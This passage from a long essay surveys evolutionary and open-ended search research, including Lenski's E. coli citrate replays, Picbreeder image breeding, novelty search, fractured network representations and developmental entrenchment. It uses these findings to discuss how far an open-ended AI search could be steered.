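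These findings are consistent with the replays. Ordinary *E. coli* can evolve citrate use quickly under direct selection in the right conditions, but under the fixed conditions of the replays, the chance of evolving it depended on earlier mutations. The daily glucose doesn't seem to explain the whole delay either. In two of Blount's three replays, bacteria spent weeks on plates with citrate and no glucose, and the ancestor still produced no citrate-using mutants. Small differences in procedure also affect the results, since the third replay produced far fewer mutants than Blount expected from the second.

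The faster result is more encouraging for steering. Someone who knows which trait they want, and can build an environment that rewards little else, may not have to wait thirty thousand generations for it to arise by chance. But this worked for an ability that was only a few mutations away, and rewarding only the final result failed for EQU, which needs many parts.

Some biologists would reply that even unlikely steps happen if there is enough time. Blount discusses a study of bryozoans, small colonial sea animals, in which two features could evolve only after a certain kind of spine had appeared. The features took a further 22 and 33 million years to evolve, but then evolved several times. History may therefore have affected when these features evolved more than whether they did. A computer run has to stop at some point, however, so a long delay could still keep a feature from evolving during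 the run.

### Separating chance, history and adaptation

The evidence so far concerns a single trait. In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues measured how much chance, history and adaptation each contribute to an outcome. As Blount and colleagues describe it, they took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and used each to found three new populations. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar. Populations with the same founder share a history, so differences among them must come from chance. Consistent differences between groups with different founders come from history.

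Suppose each founder $i$ starts $n$ populations, and the $j$-th of these ends with fitness

$$y_{ij}=\mu+h_i+c_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $h_i$ is the effect of having founder $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is what is left over. Adaptation is the rise in $\mu$ between start and finish. Chance is the variance of the leftovers, $\sigma_c^2$, and history is the variance of the founder effects, $\sigma_h^2$. A founder's average $\bar y_i$ also contains some luck, which has to be subtracted:

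$$\sigma_h^2=\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_i)-\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For example, suppose founder A starts with a fitness of 0.6 on maltose, founder B starts with 1.0, and each starts two populations. The table gives three invented results. In each, average fitness rises from 0.8 to 1.2, so adaptation is 0.4. The variances are rounded, and negative estimates count as zero.

| Final fitness, founder A | Final fitness, founder B | History ($\sigma_h^2$) | Chance ($\sigma_c^2$) |
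|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 and 1.21 | 1.19 and 1.21 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 and 1.01 | 1.39 and 1.41 | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
| 1.00 and 1.40 | 1.00 and 1.40 | 0 | 0.08 |

In the top row, a designer can start from either founder and expect the same result. In the middle row, choosing the founder is an effective way to steer. In the bottom row, the choice of founder makes no difference, so the designer has to run many copies and keep the good ones. An experimenter who looked only at average fitness could not tell these situations apart.

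Travisano's results were much like the top row. The founders differed greatly in fitness on maltose, but their descendants soon had similar fitness. In later experiments of this kind, genetic differences between founders often persisted even when fitness converged, and sometimes fitness did not fully converge. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports one such lasting effect in *E. coli*, where history limited how far populations diversified.

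In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami applied the method to digital organisms. They moved populations adapted to one environment into another and let them evolve again. The populations adapted quickly, but history still had a significant effect on their fitness. It mattered more when the two environments were similar than when they were very different. In both cases the populations quickly lost computations that the new environment did not reward, just as the bit strings would lose their leading 1.

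### Forking an open-ended search

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed splitting an open-ended search into copies with different random seeds, which would be a replay experiment of this kind. The copies share everything up to the split, so any divergence comes from chance events after it. In 2020 they knew of some early work on chance in evolutionary algorithms, but none on safety or the newer open-ended algorithms. They want researchers to run such studies on low-stakes systems before anyone has a system that could produce general intelligence.

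The experimenter would learn more by forking at several different times, for the same reason that Blount used samples of different ages. If an outcome is rare among early forks and common among later ones, something in between made it likely, so that is the period to examine. Blount cites work by Yedid and Bell in which digital organisms with no prior history reached many different end states, but became more restricted as their history accumulated. If an AI search behaved the same way, outcomes would vary more among its early forks than among its later ones, so most of the opportunity to steer it would come early.

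A fork experiment tests whether outcomes can be predicted. To test whether they can also be controlled, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a second system to choose the rewards. This system would be given an exact description of the desired result and would learn which explicit incentives make the search produce it. This test would not help with goals that nobody can describe exactly, but it could show whether the search responds reliably to incentives.

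Forked runs can also give false reassurance. If an outcome has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, the probability that it occurs in none of twelve runs is $0.99^{12}$, or about 89%. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Stopping too early is just as misleading. If Lenski had ended his experiment at generation 30,000, he would have reported that none of the twelve populations could grow on citrate.

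The result also depends on what the experimenter compares. After 2,000 generations, Lenski's populations had improved by similar amounts on glucose, the food they evolved on. On maltose and lactose, which they had never encountered, the variance between populations was about a hundred times greater, because selection had kept them alike only in the conditions where they evolved. Forked AI agents with nearly identical scores could likewise differ in an unfamiliar environment, as the two robot vacuum controllers did.

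## Picbreeder: images that could be found but not aimed at

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures much as people breed dogs. It ran from 2008 until about 2016 without any overall goal. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 evolved images after seven years. Users started with simple geometric patterns and ended up with pictures of skulls, butterflies, cars and dolphins.

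Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida, helped build the site. He and Brian Woolley later tried to evolve some of its pictures again on purpose, using the same algorithm, and mostly failed. In Avida, EQU never evolved when only the finished function earned a reward. The Picbreeder result is more worrying than that for anyone who wants to steer evolution, because even a slight resemblance to the target raised a picture's score.

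### How users bred a picture

A user saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents. The program made the next 15 by mutating the parents' genomes, and mixing them if there were several. Users could publish a picture they liked, and others could branch from it by starting their own session with its offspring. A long lineage therefore usually had several breeders with different tastes and no agreed goal.

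Each picture's genome is a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). It takes a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance from the centre, and calculates the pixel's brightness or colour. Running the network once for every pixel draws the picture. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine wave, which repeats, or a bell curve, which is symmetrical.

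For example, suppose one node computes $s=e^{-x^2}$, which has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. Later nodes that depend on $x$ only through $s$ compute a function $f(s,y)$, which is also the same on the left and right of the picture. A mutation in one of those nodes changes both sides together.

An algorithm called NEAT mutates the networks. It starts with very small networks, occasionally adds a node or a connection, and on Picbreeder never removes any. Features that appear early can therefore become the basis for later ones.

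*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traced the published ancestors of one of Picbreeder's car images. A face led to an eye, the eye to a frog, and the frog to the car. Somebody looking for a car would have had no reason to keep the face. The ancestors of the site's best-known skull include a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

Woolley and Stanley (2011) report in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that users who wanted a particular picture often found Picbreeder frustrating. Novices with no particular picture in mind often evolved something appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

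### Setting the pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley chose six pictures from the site and made each one the target of an automatic search. They kept NEAT and the same kind of network, but replaced the user with a formula that scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target. The formula compared the brightness of every pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. Each population had 150 pictures instead of 15, and each run could last up to 30,000 generations. A run succeeded if its average error fell below about 6%.

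| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Functions and connections, original | Functions and connections, re-evolved (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 6 and 5 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 and 7 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 10 and 16 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 9 and 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 25 and 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 23 and 57 | none |

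Only 26 of the 120 runs succeeded, and 25 of those were for the two plainest pictures. The successful runs took thousands of generations on average, and the networks they produced were larger than the originals.

A bad scoring formula could have caused this, so Woolley and Stanley tested the formula. They gave evolution the correct wiring for the Simple picture and had it find only the strengths of the five connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations. The formula could therefore guide a search that didn't have to invent any structure, at least for the easiest target.

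They attribute the failure to the stepping stones instead. For about the first seven generations, the ancestors of the original Eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure of similarity would have been even more likely to reject them. Selecting by score also favors patching, where one mutation raises the score by fixing a small area, the next fixes another, and each may add something to the network. The successful Crescent networks ended up with nearly four times as many connections as the original.

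The explanation is convincing, but the experiment doesn't show that a search without a target is a better way to get a skull. Picbreeder's users produced this skull once, without aiming for it, and Woolley and Stanley write that evolving it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. The experiment also changed two things at once, adding a target and replacing people with a formula.

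Comparing 74 generations with 30,000 is also a little unfair, because the 74 count only the skull's line of descent and not the sessions that led elsewhere. Earle and colleagues report that the average session lasted slightly more than 20 generations. At 15 pictures per generation, users saw roughly three million pictures in producing the site's 9,758 published images. A single automatic run could score 4.5 million. The two searches were thus similar in size, but Picbreeder's users found thousands of pictures that somebody thought worth publishing, while an automatic run usually produced a poor copy of a single picture.

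This helps someone who would be happy with any interesting result, but not someone who needs a particular one. An open search may also find things that nobody should want. An ugly picture on Picbreeder did no harm because users could ignore it, but other discoveries could be dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency controls what they work on and what they share. The first society seems likely to progress much faster, but it might discover new weapons along the way.

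### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

If the right stepping stones don't resemble the target, one option is to keep anything that is new. Joel Lehman and Stanley turned this into an algorithm called novelty search. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested it on simulated robots that had to drive through a maze. NEAT evolved the neural networks that controlled the robots. One version of the experiment rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal, and the other for finishing somewhere new.

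The novelty of a robot $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ robots whose behaviour was most similar:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they appeared. In the maze, the distance between two robots is the squared distance between their final positions. A robot that finishes where many others have finished scores badly, even if it is right next to the goal.

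| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal. Robots rewarded for closeness to the goal collect in these dead ends, because getting out means first moving away from the goal. In that maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random. In the medium maze it worked every time, but it needed about three times as many trials as novelty search and produced networks with nearly three times as many connections.

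Novelty search has no target, but its designer still has some control over where it goes. Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as different if they finished in different places, which matters in a maze. When they instead counted only how far from the goal each robot finished, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots at the same distance on opposite sides of the goal then counted as the same, so a robot in a dead end could keep a useful stepping stone from counting as new. Novelty search still worked well with other changes, such as recording 200 positions along each robot's route.

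Removing two outer walls lowered the success rate much more, to 5%, which was not significantly better than rewarding closeness to the goal. A robot could leave the maze and stop at endless new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about mazes. Lehman and Stanley accept that their method is "not a panacea". This limitation will probably matter a lot to anyone hoping to evolve minds, because an agent can be new and useless in practically endless ways.

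### Do ambitious targets always mislead?

Lehman and Stanley draw a general lesson from results like these. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* gives the strongest version, which is that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative it is to score candidates by how close they come to it. If this is right, scoring candidates by their resemblance to a benevolent general intelligence would be nearly hopeless.

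The six Picbreeder targets support the claim only roughly. A user found the Warp in five generations, and its original network is smaller than the Eye's, yet all 20 attempts to evolve the image again failed. So the difficulty of evolving an image again doesn't simply rise with the size of its original network or the number of generations it first took to find.

A stronger objection is that another method can produce the skull when given it as a target. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce that error. After 100,000 steps, the network produced a skull that looked the same as the original.

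The encoding mattered too. When Kumar and colleagues kept the skull's original wiring and started from random weights, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts. It worked once they converted the wiring into regular layers, with every node connected to all the nodes in the next layer. The converted network can perform the same computation but has more connections for gradient descent to adjust.

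Evolution can also do better with a different kind of selection. Earle and colleagues note that quality-diversity algorithms, which keep good examples of many different kinds, help reach known Picbreeder images. So whether a target misleads a search depends on the method and the encoding as well as the target.

Objectives also worked for EQU, once simpler functions were rewarded too, and for growth on citrate. But in all these cases the experimenters could recognise success exactly. Gradient descent needed every pixel of the finished skull image as a target, so it could not have discovered the skull, and nobody has a finished benevolent intelligence to use as a target.

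Giving up the target isn't enough to produce Picbreeder's results either. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its users with vision-language models, which process both images and text. They gave the models no target, but judged their collection less evocative and less diverse than the human one. One of the models' cars descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. These steps are smaller than the ones human users took from a face to a frog to a car.

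When random choices replaced the models' choices, one measure of visual variety fell only from 0.614 to 0.610, so by that measure the models' choices contributed almost nothing. Much of the original site's success may therefore have come from people choosing what they found interesting, which is itself a kind of guidance.

### Which parts change together

People differ a lot in leg length, but each person's two legs are nearly always about the same length because mutations tend to affect both together. This is an example of canalization, the evolved tendency of mutations to vary some combinations of traits and leave others unchanged. Canalization helps evolution because fewer mutations are wasted on bodies that could not work.

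Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, looked for it in 13 Picbreeder networks. They varied one connection weight at a time from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and noted what changed in the picture. They studied *Spotlight Casting Shadow* most closely. The other 12 were the images that users had branched from most.

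*Spotlight Casting Shadow* shows an object, its shadow and a spotlight. Some connections change only the object's size, some only the shadow's, and some only the size or position of the spotlight. Others make the object and its shadow grow together, as if the object were blocking the light. No connection changes the object and the spotlight without changing the shadow.

Huizinga and colleagues acknowledge that the method is subjective, because a person has to decide what counts as "the object". They asked paid online workers who did not know the hypothesis to label the same network, and the workers' labels were similar. They could afford this check for only one network.

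CPPNs don't always turn out this way. In a picture called *Dolphin*, most connections change the water along with the dolphin's eye, snout and head. Users rarely branched from it, and its descendants were generally poor.

The useful kinds of variation can also outlast the picture in which they first appear. NEAT gives every new connection a permanent label, so researchers can trace it through a lineage. One connection controls the size and shape of the keyhole in a picture called *Doorknob*. In *Spotlight Casting Shadow*, 61 generations later, the same connection controls only the size of the object. After another 35 generations, it controls the size and shape of a standing man. In all three pictures, the connection changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

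Users couldn't see the networks, so they couldn't choose canalization directly. Huizinga and colleagues think users favoured it indirectly by looking for interesting changes. A user may well keep a picture in which the whole keyhole has grown, but has little reason to keep one in which a few pixels have changed. A search towards a fixed target keeps small changes that bring the picture closer to the target, so its network fills up with parts that each adjust a small area. Huizinga and colleagues therefore suggest that having no goal was important.

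They argued for this explanation but did not test it, since they had no version of Picbreeder with a goal for comparison. The site's statistics are also weak evidence for it. Networks that were more modular than expected by chance tended to have more published descendants, but the correlation was only 0.026, and for hierarchical structure it was 0.037. Both are statistically significant, but each accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the number of descendants.

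Some of the earlier work they describe also suggests that a search with goals can still produce canalization, as long as the goals change. Kouvaris and colleagues evolved simulated insects in an environment that alternately favoured different combinations of wings and antennae. When the environment changed at the right frequency, mutations came to switch whole wings or antennae on or off instead of producing fragments of them.

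Huizinga and colleagues explain that canalization can evolve when selection keeps one requirement constant while others vary. For example, mismatched legs may always be a disadvantage while the best leg length changes. A designer could try to use this by rewarding one trait in every environment and changing everything else. Mutations might then become less likely to disturb that trait, though nobody has shown that this works for anything as complicated as a goal.

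### The same skull with different insides

Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network that draws a skull like the evolved one, but the two networks work differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and lasts through the later ones, and different nodes handle the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pattern becomes symmetrical only in the final layer, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of irregular shapes.

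Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two halves of the skull separately instead of using one calculation for both. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it only distorts the picture.

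Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple, and it remained when they trained networks with more conventional node functions. But three pictures are a small sample, and the networks are tiny. They also suspect that large language models have this problem. They mention that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it used a different method for animals. GPT-4 got both right, but we can't tell from its answers whether it learned a single method or just more separate ones.

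The order of discovery may explain the difference. Symmetry entered the skull's lineage between generations 20 and 36, well before any image looked like a skull, so later features could build on it. Gradient descent optimized for the finished picture from the start. But the evolved network also grew from a small one, and people guided its evolution, so the effect of order is hard to isolate. NEAT alone does not seem to explain the difference, because Woolley and Stanley used it too and got bloated networks.

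Later work has made it less likely that only a goal-free search can produce a well-organised network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same three pictures, removed nodes that duplicated each other and varied the number of layers. They then changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same thing. In their best trained networks, 18% to 28% of weights passed this test, depending on the picture, compared with 57% to 86% in the evolved originals. When they removed the same number of connections in other ways, no weights passed. The right wiring and depth clearly help, but the trained networks still fell well short of the evolved ones.

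Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, took a more direct approach by training a second network to compress the activity of the first, and penalising the first when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had a visibly more regular internal structure. Stanley, a co-author, had argued for years against relying on objectives, but this method adds another one, so that the network is rewarded for how it is organised as well as for what it produces. If the method works for larger systems, designers may be able to get some of the benefits of Picbreeder's undirected search while still choosing the target.

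Organisation matters for steering because a system may keep changing after someone has checked it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as a case in which two systems agree on everything observed but respond differently to interventions. The two skull networks are an unusually clear example because they give practically the same output at every pixel, and those pixels are all the inputs they have. Their difference shows up only when their weights change, as they would in further evolution or training. The robot vacuum controllers, by contrast, behaved differently once the floor changed, so a tester could have caught the problem by trying more floors.

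Pictures have no goals, so this is at most an analogy. But if it holds, two agents could pass every behavioural test equally well, and one could lose its good behaviour after a little more evolution while the other kept it. To tell them apart beforehand, a designer would have to look inside them or try out small changes, as Huizinga and colleagues did with the pictures.

The skull's history also suggests that a designer would have the most influence early on. The user who kept the first symmetrical pattern affected nearly everything that came after it, including a skull that nobody had thought of yet. Later users could reshape the eyes or mouth fairly easily, but removing the symmetry would have disturbed everything built on it. The early stages of an embryo's development are hard to change for the same reason.

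## The developmental lock: how early stages become fixed

Fish, birds and humans look very different as adults, but partway through development their embryos look much alike. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, explains that later stages of development build on earlier ones, so a mutation that changes an early stage is likely to upset many later ones, and few such mutations survive. He illustrated the idea with a combination lock, adapted from one that Herbert Simon had used to explain how complicated things can evolve quickly.

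### Two combination locks

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts altogether.

A smaller lock with ten wheels of ten positions each has $10^{10}$, or ten billion, combinations. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the correct position, the thief needs at most ten trials per wheel, or 100 in total.

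Simon thought that stable intermediate forms help evolution the way clicks help the thief open the lock, because each one preserves the progress made so far. The rewards for simpler functions in Avida worked much like clicks. Populations rewarded only for EQU had to evolve it without those intermediate rewards.

The clicks help so much because the correct position of each wheel doesn't depend on the others. In Wimsatt's version, which he called the developmental lock, moving a wheel changes the correct position of every wheel to its right, but of none to its left. A thief who works from left to right can still open this lock in at most 100 trials, since each wheel stays solved while he works on the next. If he works from right to left, every move changes the correct positions of the wheels he has already set. The wheels stand for stages of development, with the earliest on the left.

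Now suppose the lock is open, and someone turns one wheel to a second position that also works, as long as the wheels to its right are changed to match. If it is wheel 10, there are no wheels to its right, so the lock stays open. If it is wheel 1, the other nine wheels all need new positions. Finding them takes up to 90 more trials with clicks and up to a billion without.

A thief can leave the lock shut during those 90 trials, but embryos must keep developing successfully while their later stages evolve to fit an early change. A mutation in an early stage can therefore spread only if the later stages already work well enough with it. If a change to wheel 1 sets new correct positions at random, each of the nine other wheels has a one in ten chance of already being correct, and the chance that all nine are is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. After a change to wheel 9, only wheel 10 has to match,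 so the chance is one in ten.

Simon and Wimsatt disagree about how common each kind of lock is. Simon argued that most complex systems in nature are "nearly decomposable", meaning their parts interact strongly within subsystems and only weakly between them. Wimsatt thinks many systems can't be divided into subsystems this cleanly, and that the order in which their parts formed still matters. Real organisms have some of both, so it is more useful to ask how much depends on a given part.

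### The odds of changing an early stage

Stages of development are more forgiving than the wheels of a lock. Let $q$ be the probability that a later stage still works after an earlier one has changed, and assume that each later stage survives or fails independently. A change at stage $k$ of $n$ then leaves everything working with probability

$$q^{\,n-k}.$$

The developmental lock is the case where $q=0.1$. The table shows what happens when $q=0.9$, which gives each later stage a good chance of surviving.

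| Stage changed | Chance that everything still works, 10 stages | Chance that everything still works, 50 stages |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| Fifth | 0.59 | 0.009 |
| Second to last | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Last | 1 | 1 |

The first stage is the same in both systems, but it is much harder to change in the longer one. Finding a random change to it that leaves the system working would take, on average, about three attempts with ten stages and about 175 with 50. Even then, the change might only be harmless, and a useful change would be rarer still.

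These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If $q$ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the chance for the first of 50 stages rises from 0.006 to 0.61. If the later stages all survive or fail together, the chance is $q$ regardless of how many there are. So the model is better for understanding how small risks can add up to lock-in than for predicting how fast any real organism will evolve.

In most organisms, a stage also affects only some of the later ones. *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) therefore describes an organism as a network, with an arrow from each part or event to whatever it affects. The generative entrenchment of a part is how much of the system depends on it, directly or through a chain of arrows. Its simplest measure is the number of parts that can be reached from it by following the arrows. If the first of 50 stages affects only nine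 others, directly or indirectly, the exponent in the formula is 9 instead of 49, and the chance of a harmless change is back up to 0.39.

Wimsatt and Schank predict from this that parts that appear early in development will usually be more entrenched than parts that appear late. They also predict that changes to entrenched parts will less often be improvements and more often be disastrous, so these parts should change less during evolution and more species should share them. For example, tetrapods have evolved hands, wings and flippers, but none has more than four limbs.

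They also studied entrenchment in simulations, starting from a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. He had simulated populations of 100 gene networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections, and selected for resemblance to an ideal network. Each ideal connection a network lost reduced its fitness by the same amount. After 1,000 generations, mutation had replaced about 45% of the ideal connections. Kauffman concluded that selection could not preserve the exact wiring of large networks.

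Wimsatt and Schank made losing a connection more harmful the more genes were downstream of it. Their networks also lost about half of the ideal connections, but almost all the lost connections had few genes downstream. Fairly small differences in harm were enough to produce this pattern. The simulation suggests that when selection is too weak to preserve everything, the parts that many others depend on are the ones that last. It doesn't show that entrenched parts are more harmful to lose, because the model assumed it.

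Entrenchment also occurs outside embryos. *Articulating Babel* (Wimsatt, 2019) applies the idea to skills that people have to learn in a certain order, such as mathematics. Students practise the early skills until they become almost automatic, and the later ones depend on them. Wimsatt treats this as a source of structure in how cultures evolve. *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) extends entrenchment to technology.

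### How parts lose the ability to live alone

Entrenchment explains why a part is hard to change once much depends on it, but not why so much comes to depend on it. One reason is that building on existing parts is useful. *Supply-driven evolution* (Xue, Chindelevitch and Guichard, 2023) proposes that dependence can also build up just because the mutations that increase it are more common.

Selection can't favour a variant that hasn't appeared yet, so a type of change that appears more often has more chances to succeed. Mutation can therefore influence the direction of evolution. Once two variants are present, though, even weak selection for one easily outweighs a tendency to mutate into the other. For much of the twentieth century, evolutionary biologists thought mutation had little influence on evolution's direction. Stoltzfus (2018) recounts in *Understanding bias in the introduction of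 variation as an evolutionary cause* that they defined evolution as a change in how common existing gene variants were, and did not count the introduction of new variants as an evolutionary cause.

Xue and colleagues express this as a product. Let $u$ be a change in some trait, such as body length. The probability that the next mutation changes the trait by $u$ and then spreads through the population is

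$$p(u)=\zeta_U(u)\,\beta(u).$$

The first factor, $\zeta_U(u)$, is the supply, or how often mutations produce the change. The second, $\beta(u)$, is the degree of benefit. It combines the chance that such a mutation is helpful, the average benefit of the helpful ones, and a constant for how easily a helpful mutation can still die out by chance. Supply and benefit count equally, so a change that is half as beneficial is just as likely to happen if mutations produce it twice as often.

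Suppose 90% of mutations make an animal smaller, with a benefit of 0.01, and 10% make it larger, with a benefit of 0.03. The next mutation then has a 0.009 probability of making the population smaller and a 0.003 probability of making it larger. Evolution will usually make the animals smaller at first, although being larger is three times as beneficial.

A smaller animal may do better even in an environment that favours larger ones, because an animal can become smaller in many ways, for example by having smaller cells or fewer of them, and some of those ways may have other advantages. Xue and colleagues simulated a case where the environment favoured high values of a trait but most mutations lowered it. Averaged over 200 runs, the trait went down. When they removed the bias in the mutations, it went up.

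They then apply this to two organisms that have joined into one and now reproduce together. A mutation in either part affects both how well the whole organism does and how well that part would do alone, but selection now acts only on the first effect. Most mutations that affect a part's ability to live alone reduce it, because there are more ways to break something than to improve it. If some of these mutations help the whole, they will spread, and each one will make separation a little harder. Eventually neither part can survive alone, even if selection never favored dependence itself.

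To test this, Xue and colleagues simulated strings of digits that could join together and split apart. Strings lost 2% of their fitness with each doubling in length, so the environment was biased against joining. Many joined strings soon split again, but some never did. In one run they examined closely, 92.7% of mutations harmed the joined string and only 6.9% helped it. Most of the helpful mutations made the string's two halves less fit on their own.

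Gene duplication is a simpler example of a related effect. When an organism accidentally gains a second copy of a gene, either copy can lose one of its functions without harm. If the two copies lose different functions, the organism needs both to do what one gene did before. Xue and colleagues cite this as an example of constructive neutral evolution, in which harmless mutations create the dependence. Their own mechanism also works when every mutation that spreads is beneficial.

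### How long a structure lasts

Xue and colleagues also generalise their result to any structure that makes new features possible, as a backbone makes many kinds of limbs possible. Suppose the structure allows $N$ new features, and the lineage has evolved $n$ of them. If the lineage loses the structure, it loses all $n$ features too. They assume that the chance of this loss being an improvement is proportional to $\mu^n$, where $\mu$ is between 0 and 1, so it shrinks as $n$ grows.

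At first, there are $N$ features to gain and none to lose, so most changes add features. The number of ways to gain one equals the number of ways to lose one only when $n$ reaches $N/2$. By that time, losing the structure would be very costly. In the simplest case, where gaining a feature is exactly as beneficial as losing one, the expected time before the lineage loses the structure grows at least as fast as

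$$\left(\frac{2}{1+\mu}\right)^{N}.$$

The expression rises steeply with the number of features the structure allows. If each lost feature has a 10% chance of being harmful, and losing the structure benefits the organism only when more than half of the lost features are harmful, the formula gives a $\mu$ of about 0.73. The expression is then about 360 times as large for a structure that allows 50 features as for one that allows 10.

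The calculation treats the features as independent, which is unlikely to be true of real organisms. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that requiring more than half of the losses to be improvements is arbitrary, but they say any other fraction would lead to the same kind of result.

The mathematics of their wider theory also assumes that selection is strong, that helpful mutations are rare and have small effects, and that they spread one at a time. The bias in the supply of mutations has to last, and whether it does is an open question. Most importantly, the environment must not select too directly for the trait. If only animals of one exact size can survive, a supply of smaller mutants won't make much difference. For joined organisms, this means the mechanism works only if some mutations help the whole while harming a part's ability to live alone. Xue and colleagues say that nobody has measured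 the relevant quantity.

Nature also has exceptions. Multicellular fungi have evolved into single-celled yeasts several times. Some solitary animals descend from ancestors that lived in highly cooperative colonies like those of ants, and some complex cells have lost their mitochondria, the former bacteria that supply most cells with energy. Xue and colleagues point out that many of these losses happened early, when colonies or many-celled bodies were still rudimentary. Their theory would lead us to expect this, since little depended on the structure yet. They explain the missing mitochondria differently, as an extreme case of dependence in which the host cell absorbed its partner completely. That may be right, but their theory is hard to refute if both keeping and losing a partner count as signs of dependence.

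### What embryos show

The earliest stages of vertebrate embryos vary a lot between species. A frog's whole egg divides into cells, for example, while a chick starts as a small disc of cells on top of a large yolk. If entrenchment simply increased the earlier a stage occurred, embryos of different species would instead be most alike at the very beginning and would gradually diverge. The nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel published famous drawings of vertebrate embryos that seem to show this pattern, but he left out the earliest stages.

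Many biologists now describe development as an hourglass. Embryos of related groups start out different, become most similar in the middle of development, and then diverge again. In vertebrates, the narrow part of the hourglass comes when the basic body plan is taking shape. Comparisons among fruit fly species and among vertebrates have also found that gene activity differs least in the middle of development. Some biologists have argued, however, that the middle stages vary too much to count as a narrow part.

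Closely related species can differ in early development and still end up alike as adults. Most sea urchins first become larvae that swim and feed, then turn into spiny adults. Some species have lost the feeding larva and develop more or less directly into adults. According to Wimsatt and Schank, changes in early development are also relatively common in amphibians.

Wimsatt and Schank admit that this is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. They suspect that early stages are still entrenched within each lineage, because disturbing them in experiments usually causes damage, but that different lineages have found different routes to the same middle stage. The middle stage would then be canalized, like the parts of Picbreeder's images that changed together. They also point out that their models leave out spare copies of genes, other kinds of backup, and changes in how separate the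 parts are, all of which can reduce how much depends on an early stage. They add that biologists on all sides seem to accept entrenchment as an explanation for what happens after the narrow middle stage.

The biologist Rudolf Raff suggested another explanation for the hourglass. Very early on, an embryo has few parts that could interfere with each other. Late in development, it has many parts, but they are mostly separate, so a change to a finger has little effect on the liver. In the middle stages, the parts exchange signals across the whole body, and a single mutation can upset many of them. If Raff is right, the middle stages change least because the most depends on them. This is consistent with entrenchment, even though these stages are not the earliest.

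This rescue works only if researchers can measure dependence without looking at how much a stage has changed. Wimsatt and Schank note that geneticists often treat a lack of change as evidence that a gene is important, and also predict that important genes will hardly change. Both inferences can be reasonable, but together they can't test the theory. A better test is to alter a part and count what goes wrong.

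Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, including giraffes, which would seem to benefit from more. The biologist Frietson Galis and colleagues have found that changes in this number tend to come with serious defects elsewhere in the body. Sloths and manatees, which have unusually slow metabolisms, are the exceptions. The number seems to have stuck because mutations that change it also affect other parts of the body, and probably not because seven is especially good.

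### Conserved parts that help the rest to vary

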